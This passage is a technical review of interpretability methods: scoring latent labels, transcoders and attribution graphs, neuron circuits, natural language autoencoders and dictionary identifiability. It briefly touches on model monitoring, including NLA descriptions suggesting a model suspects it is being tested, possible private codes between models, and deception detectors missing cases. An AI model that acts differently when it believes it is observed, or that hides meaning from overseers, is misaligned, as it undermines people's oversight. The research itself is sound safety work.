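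Several choices can change a latent's label, including which text people sample and which extracts they use as examples. In the first sample that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the latents in a large Gemma 2 dictionary were never active, so there was nothing to base a label on. This fell to 1% with text closer to the dictionary's training data. Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be precise but fit only those examples, while labels based on examples drawn evenly from every level of activity can be too broad to be informative.

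Some latents are hard to explain from input texts, however the texts are selected. EleutherAI describes one that was active on various prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, in which the labelling model failed to identify a pattern. The next tokens the latent made more likely, such as "she", "her" and "herself", showed that its role was to promote female pronouns. It was active on those words and punctuation marks because a pronoun might come next.

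### Scoring a label

Because a label is a guess, the software tests it on text that the labelling model wasn't given. In simulation scoring, a second language model gets only the label and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activity. Detection is simpler and takes less compute: the second model identifies which of several extracts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each extract are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. For latents like the one that promotes pronouns, Paulo and colleagues added an intervention score. They strengthen the latent while the original model generates text, then measure how much easier it becomes to guess the label from that text.

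A label's score depends heavily on the test texts. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and a collection of texts has 200 instances of "stop", 10 after "don't" and 10 after "won't". The label "the word stop" covers all 20 instances where the latent is active, but also the 180 where it isn't. The label "stop after don't" covers no inactive instances but misses half of the active ones. If the test compares the active instances with random text, which hardly ever contains "stop", the broader label will get an almost perfect score. EleutherAI has tried using texts that activate similar latents as harder counterexamples.

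Recent work suggests that the scores of individual latents are fairly unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored several hundred latents from two language models while varying the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. This instability did not show in the averages. The mean detection score on that model stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text, but the ten best latents under one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best under another. Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout.

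Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a latent for programming terms should score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found large shifts between two collections of general web text, which such differences in content can't easily explain. A researcher who selects a latent for its high score should therefore check that the score is similar on new examples.

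The less accurate of two labels can also score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined automatic labels for 50 latents of a small Gemma 2 model and judged 19 inadequate. Seven didn't capture the latent's range properly, seven described the input when the latent was about the output, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a latent that responded to tokens ending in "u".

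They then asked interpretability researchers to write careful labels for 27 latents. These averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for the automatic ones. For one latent, the automatic label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The researchers' label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that careful labels do badly because they are written to cover the many weak and untidy activations, which makes them harder for the scoring model to apply. The sample is small, and the view that the careful labels are better rests partly on the pair's own criteria. Still, the "so far" example shows that a label can score lower because it is more thorough.

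### From latents to an attribution graph

An SAE shows which latents are active at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them or how they affect the answer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, sits between one layer's latents and the next layer's. A latent affects later latents through many nonlinear MLP neurons, so the strength of the connection can differ for every prompt.

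Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this by replacing the MLP. A transcoder has an encoder, a decoder and sparse latents, like an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its own input it takes the MLP's input, m, and tries to produce the MLP's output, y:

z = ReLU(Em + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The direct contribution of latent i to latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is then

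zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i and eⱼ is the encoder row of latent j. If latent i has an activity of 3 and the dot product is 0.4, it contributes 1.2. The activity changes with the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes a connection that holds for all prompts.

A similar calculation shows how strongly each token in the model's vocabulary contributes directly to a latent's activation. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues hypothesized from these tokens, without looking at any texts, that the latent responds to Polish surnames.

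Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to whole models. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of latents from every layer up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) z(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version put them all in the first layer. The shorter explanation may leave out steps that the model takes, so it isn't necessarily more accurate.

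Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time on test prompts where the original was right but not very confident. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, fix the attention patterns (which determine how much information each token position takes from the others) and normalisation factors at the values from that run, and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. The local version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

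With these parts held fixed, one latent affects the next only through multiplication by constants and addition. The attribution from latent s to latent t is A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t), the activity of s times the weight of the connection. The attributions coming into a latent sum to its value before the threshold, much as the attributions of utilisation and late payments summed to the rise in predicted risk. Together, these attributions form a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens through the active latents to the possible next tokens, called an attribution graph.

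### Pruning and grouping

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with a made-up organisation. The 18-layer model completes the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". About a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections between them, so the researchers have to discard most of the graph of these connections.

They do this by calculating how much each latent influences the output along all possible paths. First, they ignore the signs of the attributions and convert those entering each latent into shares that sum to 1. If latent P supplies 50% of the input to latent Q, and Q supplies 40% of the input to the output, the path through Q has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If P also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.3. With the shares in a matrix M, a single formula does this for every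 pair:

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The software keeps the most influential latents, which together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then prunes the connections between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the latents and about one connection in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose the cut-offs by hand to balance detail against readability. For another acronym, different cut-offs left anything from 27 to 236 nodes.

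People then label the remaining latents and group them. In the DAG example, three latents were active on the word "Digital", responding to it in different contexts and capitalisations. Only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one. Each of the three words that supply a letter fed latents that promote its initial in the right position, and these fed others that promote "DAG". The researchers checked this account by suppressing groups of latents in the original model.

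Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of latents, but no method they tried produced all the groups they needed. They also found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones. Both the labels and the groups depend on the prompt. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the group for Michael Jordan and other celebrities included a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. It belonged in the group because it carried information about Jordan on this prompt, but anyone who labelled it from the examples that activate it most strongly would have called it "synergy".

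In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the method in nine case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including studies of how it plans ahead, refuses requests and invents facts. Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later reproduced and extended the work, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, software that lets others build such graphs for models that already have transcoders.

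Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition latents against complete data, which is rarely possible. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one of the active latents is for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. From example texts alone, they had thought a latent of this kind represented sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the texts. They then plotted the activity of each latent for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A latent for sums ending in 5 would also be active for 7 + 8, but this one depended on the 6 and the 9. They made many similar mistakes when labelling addition latents from texts, and they expect labels to be even less accurate for latents related to refusing requests, where nobody can plot every possible case.

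## Can single neurons or plain text take the place of a learned dictionary?

A learned dictionary only approximates the model it explains. Researchers also have to train it and label its latents, and the labels are often wrong. Some researchers have therefore gone back to the network's own neurons, while others train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

### Tracing a grammatical choice through neurons

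An MLP computes a long list of numbers, one for each neuron. It then multiplies this list by a matrix to get a shorter list, which it adds to the token's activation. Each neuron thus has one fixed vector, and its activity sets how much of that vector the MLP adds.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the shorter list, which comes after the mixing. Each number in the longer list passes through its own nonlinear function, much like an SAE latent, so concepts are more likely to line up with single numbers there.

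They tested this on the model Llama 3.1 8B with a standard set of grammar exercises. Each exercise is a pair of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". Harder pairs put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The quantity to explain, m, is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs. A neuron's attribution is

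(v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

where v is its activity on the original sentence and v′ its activity on the altered one. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and each unit of activity raises m by 0.2, its attribution is 0.3.

The effect of one unit can change between v′ and v, so Integrated Gradients, the older method, averages it over several points in between (ten in this study). Arora and colleagues also used RelP, which needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the given sentence, much as Ameisen and colleagues do in their local replacement models.

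The neurons with the highest attributions form a "circuit", and two tests show how good it is. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, and has no preference when every neuron is at its average activity. The researchers keep the circuit and set all other neurons to their averages. If the preference is still 3.6 points, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. Then they do the reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping everything else. If the preference drops to 0.2 points, the score is 0.05, and the ideal is zero. (They call this second score completeness, though it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total.)

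With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the mixed list, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. With RelP, that difference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. Unlike neuron circuits, the SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error, a component nobody can label.

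A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since 200 neurons that each respond to many unrelated things could score just as well. Better evidence about what the neurons mean comes from a second task, in which the model names the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found similar steps in Claude, but they first had to train a cross-layer transcoder.

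### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a meaning people can state. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped convince the field of the opposite. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as proof that networks mix unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

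Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones. This fits poorly with superposition, which predicts more mixing in smaller networks.

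Cammarata's figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activity in this kind of model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles raises the first figure, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two poles with one job each.

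The estimate also depends on how much weak activity an auditor considers and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict auditor might count against it. The audit tools also wrongly reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because they looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata calls the percentage a rough guide and says he kept it partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

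The usual comparison is with a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% for a newer model doesn't compare like with like. Cammarata's re-examination of GPT-2 XL supports this. Using modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. If he applied the same standard to both models, most of the rise came from new tools and a new standard, and only about 20 percentage points came from the newer model.

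Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the new standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures, and that it doesn't much change the outlook for interpretability. The worry is reasonable, because a determined reader can find a common thread in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests that all of them are made in Italy. That could be a discovery or a coincidence, and the only way to find out is to test new examples. Cammarata describes one such check in a passage thezvi quotes. A neuron that mostly responded to "pr" also responded to some encoded strings that looked like gibberish, and when he decoded them, they contained "pr" words.

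### Testing neurons on new text

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tested descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description, which a second model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. However, a description that is far too broad, such as "the word stop", can also pass this test.

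Tigges and colleagues also ran more demanding tests. Replacing a neuron's strong activity with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that affected the model far more than the others did, though the researchers accept that some neurons do mix roles.

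In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship programme studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's activations. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks like a mixture of topics if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

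They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test would miss a neuron that contributed one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes. No single label would fit such a neuron, so someone reading an explanation would need to know which meaning applied to the prompt.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Researchers can therefore compare neurons from different layers without first training something like a cross-layer transcoder. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

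The number of neurons is also a problem. Among the neurons in the parts of the network selected for each token, Tigges and colleagues switched off the 92.2% with the weakest activity, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But the remaining 7.8% still amounts to 320 neurons in every layer, or thousands per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of a prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is readable.

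Other sceptics doubt that readable neurons are enough to understand the model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of leading models is understood, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Before the companion paper appeared, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something quite different in combination with others. Lenders have the same problem with columns that act as proxies only in combination, but on a far smaller scale, since the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form more than 100 billion pairs.

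For some practical uses, a few well-chosen neurons may be enough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

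### Turning an activation into text and back

Neurons and latents both limit an explanation to a fixed list of units. The list might include "Russian" and "first language", but someone still has to work out that the model is representing a user whose first language is Russian. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the Russian reply, can write that as a sentence.

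An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation, h. Writing ĥ for its attempt, the loss is the average squared error:

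L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the same principle as in an SAE, except that text takes the place of the list of active latents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable if they started from plain copies. The verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a token and produced nonsense. They therefore began with a supervised warm start. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the truncated text. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The summary is only a stand-in for what the activation contains, since nobody knows its actual contents.

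The main training uses reinforcement learning and needs no summaries. For the open models in the study, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is its negative reconstruction error. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce the wording of the better descriptions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

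The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

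The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code that reconstructs activations well but that people can't understand. The warm start and a penalty that limits how far the verbaliser's writing can drift were enough to keep the text readable. The final descriptions still have the short paragraphs and topic headings of Claude's summaries, so at least their style comes from the warm start rather than the activations. But in quantitative tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, for instance about a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

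### From rabbit to mouse

To test whether a description captures something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused a poem from Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, in which the model has to complete a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, Claude 3.5 Haiku already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same point, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned rabbits.

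The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited text into activations, and they took the difference:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then rescaled Δ and added it to the model's real activation only at the line break. Because both reconstructions come from nearly the same text, many of their errors should cancel out in the subtraction.

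When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been degraded in reconstruction.

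The experiment shows that the difference between the two descriptions corresponds to a direction that affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the edit replaced one plan with another. "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit may only have made mice so prominent that the model didn't complete the rhyme.

### Descriptions with false details

The description of the poem also contained details that weren't in the prompt, including a request to fix the poem and a line about painting in a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such false details confabulations. They found that a description often has the right theme even when its specifics are wrong. For example, the description of a text about a dynasty might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions.

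The training method helps explain this, because a false detail lowers the reward only if it makes the reconstruction worse. Naming the wrong king probably lowers the reward only slightly, since the name still points the reconstructor to the right period and subject.

Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than relying on single statements. However, a verbaliser that tends to produce the same guess would repeat it even if it were wrong. Anyone can check a claim about a king against the prompt, but a claim that the model suspects it is being tested is much harder to check because nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made the prompts more realistic and found that such claims became rarer, as they would if the claims were true.

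### Asking questions with known answers

Other researchers had already trained language models to answer questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace this approach to several projects, including LatentQA by Pan and colleagues. Training requires activations for which someone already knows the answer, usually because it was in the text. For example, researchers might instruct a model to talk like a pirate, record its activations as it does so, and train a second model to answer "a pirate" when asked what role the first is playing. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct the surrounding text from activations.

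An oracle can answer a specific question that an NLA's description may not address. But someone has to think of the question, and the answer is most trustworthy in cases that resemble the oracle's training examples. Examples of models playing pirates are plentiful, but no collection of activations comes with verified answers about beliefs that a model's output doesn't reveal, so an oracle has to generalise to such questions from easier ones. Researchers can train an NLA on activations whose contents nobody knows, because its reconstruction objective doesn't need verified answers.

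### The work that remains

Researchers who use neurons don't have to learn a dictionary, but they still have to label the neurons. Explaining the grammar circuit would mean describing about 200 of them, and a description based only on what activates a neuron could miss its role, as it did with "John". Assigning contributions to neurons is easier than assigning them to latents, because neurons are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error to account for.

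An NLA also removes the need for labelling, since its output is already in words, but those words don't come with attributions. The poem edit changed every mention of rabbits, habits and carrots together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the ending. Researchers have to go back to neurons or latents to measure that, and they need separate evidence that a particular sentence is true before relying on it.

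## Is there one correct set of concepts to discover?

Two researchers who study the same trained network start from the same list of neurons, but if each learns a dictionary from the network's activations, they may get different lists of concepts. If both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well but lead to different explanations of an output, the researchers have to decide which explanation to believe. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would leave only one solution, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the units.

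### A cheaper account with a fourth latent

The triangle of concepts A, B and C can show how a dictionary may fit perfectly and still be wrong. When A and B occur together at full strength, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). This arrow also has a length of 1, so it could be the direction of a single latent. Suppose an SAE has room for a fourth latent, M (for "merged"), with exactly this direction. There are then two ways to rebuild the activation:

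| Account | Activities | Reconstruction error | L1 penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are present | A = 1, B = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| M is present | M = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both accounts reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the penalty, which is lower for M. We know M is wrong only because we made the activation from A and B ourselves. Penalising the number of active latents would lead to the same mistake.

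The merged latent would still have a lower penalty if A and B were at right angles. Their sum would have a length of 1.41, so the penalty would be 1.41 instead of 2. Merging can also lower the penalty when A and B have unequal strengths. If A is present at 1 and B at 0.6, the SAE can use M at 0.6 and A at 0.4, for a total of 1 instead of 1.6. In that case both accounts use two latents, so a penalty that only counts latents would be the same for both.

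### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Researchers had already run into this problem in work on "disentangled" representations, in which changing one underlying factor of an image, such as an object's position, changes only one number in the representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that such a representation cannot be learned from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

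Let z be a list of two or more factors that vary independently, so that their joint density is p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d). The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

almost everywhere. In other words, every number in f(z) depends on every factor in z. Images generated from z could equally have come from f(z), so the images alone can't reveal which factors are the real ones.

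For example, if position p and brightness b are independent and follow the same bell curve, then (p + b)/√2 and (p − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve, although each mixes position with brightness.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

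They point out that the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. An SAE relies on two such assumptions, that concepts add up linearly and that few are active at once. If position and brightness mostly occurred one at a time, the data would form two spokes, and the mixed versions would no longer fit the sparsity assumption, since both would be active on every point. The theorem as stated doesn't cover concepts that are usually absent, because their strengths are usually exactly zero and have no density there. It does imply that an SAE's answer depends on its assumptions as well as on the data, and the fourth latent shows that the sparsity assumption can itself favour a wrong answer.

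### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the small open model Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

Training produces latents in no particular order, so the researchers paired them one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) in both.

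The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.87, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Both dictionaries could still be correct. If a model has a billion concepts, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents could be different selections from them. But a researcher who finds no latent for a concept can't conclude that the model lacks it, because another run might have found one.

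Agreement also depends on how the SAEs are trained. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was higher between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of L1 SAEs with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of latents in common. But agreement doesn't show that the latents are right, since two SAEs with an L1 penalty could both learn M.

Agreement between SAEs can even be an accident of how they were set up. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another team had used that collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and the shared seed probably contributed to their good results.

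### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. They copied latents one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse carried information the smaller dictionary already had, which was then added twice.

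Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent one, including a latent for "make sure". Adding such latents generally improved the reconstruction. Many of the remaining latents were narrower versions of a latent in the smaller dictionary, a pattern known as splitting. Some resembled several of its latents at once.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to break such latents into parts. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

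However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The second SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so there is no more reason to treat its units as basic than the first SAE's. A model might also need a separate concept of Einstein even if the direction for Einstein overlaps with the one for scientists. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

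### Splitting and absorption

Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes two latents in a Gemma 2 dictionary, one for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and one for those starting with an uppercase "L". Anyone who needs to detect both kinds of token can combine the two latents.

They also found a more serious problem, which they named absorption. One latent was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active there instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

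The cause is the same as with M. The word "short" always starts with S, so separate latents for the two concepts would both have to be active every time the word occurs, while a merged latent can represent both by itself. In a simulation with four concepts, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when Chanin and colleagues made one concept occur only when another did. They also found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

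Absorption makes latents unreliable detectors. Even if a latent labelled "deception" is active in nearly all the examples of deception that someone checks, it could be inactive for one kind of deception that has its own latent, and the label would not show this exception.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six types of SAE on image data, including several designed to organise general and specific concepts. It linked two latents if the general one was usually active whenever the specific one was. Some of the hierarchies were sensible, such as one from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. But most types of SAE produced little more than two levels.

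One design had a built-in hierarchy that made the general latents active alongside the specific ones, but the latents meant to be specific were often broader than the general ones or had no clear meaning. Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form of absorption, in which both latents are active but the general one tends to weaken as the specific one gets stronger.

In CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, one latent for "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiards tables. A person sorting pictures by appearance wouldn't group these together, but the grouping may describe CLIP accurately. A set of concepts that is correct for a model can therefore look wrong to a person.

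### Conditions for a unique answer

Several papers from 2026 examine when only one dictionary can fit a model's activations. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat a dictionary as a theory of how activations arise, in which concepts occur at various strengths and the model mixes them. Any rival theory has to rearrange the concepts without violating the assumptions about how they occur and how they mix. If the only rearrangements that satisfy both sets of assumptions are renumbering and rescaling the concepts, the dictionary counts as unique.

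For linear mixing with at most s concepts present at once, they recover a classic condition:

spark(G) > 2s

The columns of G are the concepts' directions, and the spark of G is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. In the triangle, any two arrows are independent, but A + B + C = 0, so the spark is 3. If concepts occur only one at a time, the condition holds because 3 > 2. If two can occur together, the condition requires a spark greater than 4, so there is no guarantee.

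The result also assumes unlimited data in which every combination of s concepts can occur. This assumption fails in language whenever one concept implies another. For example, "short" implies "starts with S". Ordinary SAEs also don't enforce the spark condition.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) asks whether two training runs will produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activities for each input. It proves that the same dictionary doesn't guarantee the same activities. For instance, two runs could both learn A, B and M, but one could represent (0.5, 0.87) as A and B and the other as M.

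To prevent this, they require that for the latents active on any two inputs from the data, taken together,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the decoder, z is any set of activities for those latents, and δ is small. This means that no combination of them may come close to cancelling out. A, B and M fail because A + B − M = 0. If the condition holds, the latents occur in varied enough combinations and the reconstruction error is low, then any two runs must nearly agree.

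Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative activities, added a penalty for latents that nearly cancel, and replaced the encoder's single calculation with five successive ones. The table gives the latents active in both of two runs as a share of those active in either:

| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
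|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11% | 40% | 52% |
| With negative activities | 49% | 63% | 52% |
| With the penalty as well | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 99.7% | 37% | 36% |

The full version almost solved the artificial problem but agreed less than plain TopK on both real models, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of training the full version. Another possible reason is that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, aren't exact sums of a few concepts.

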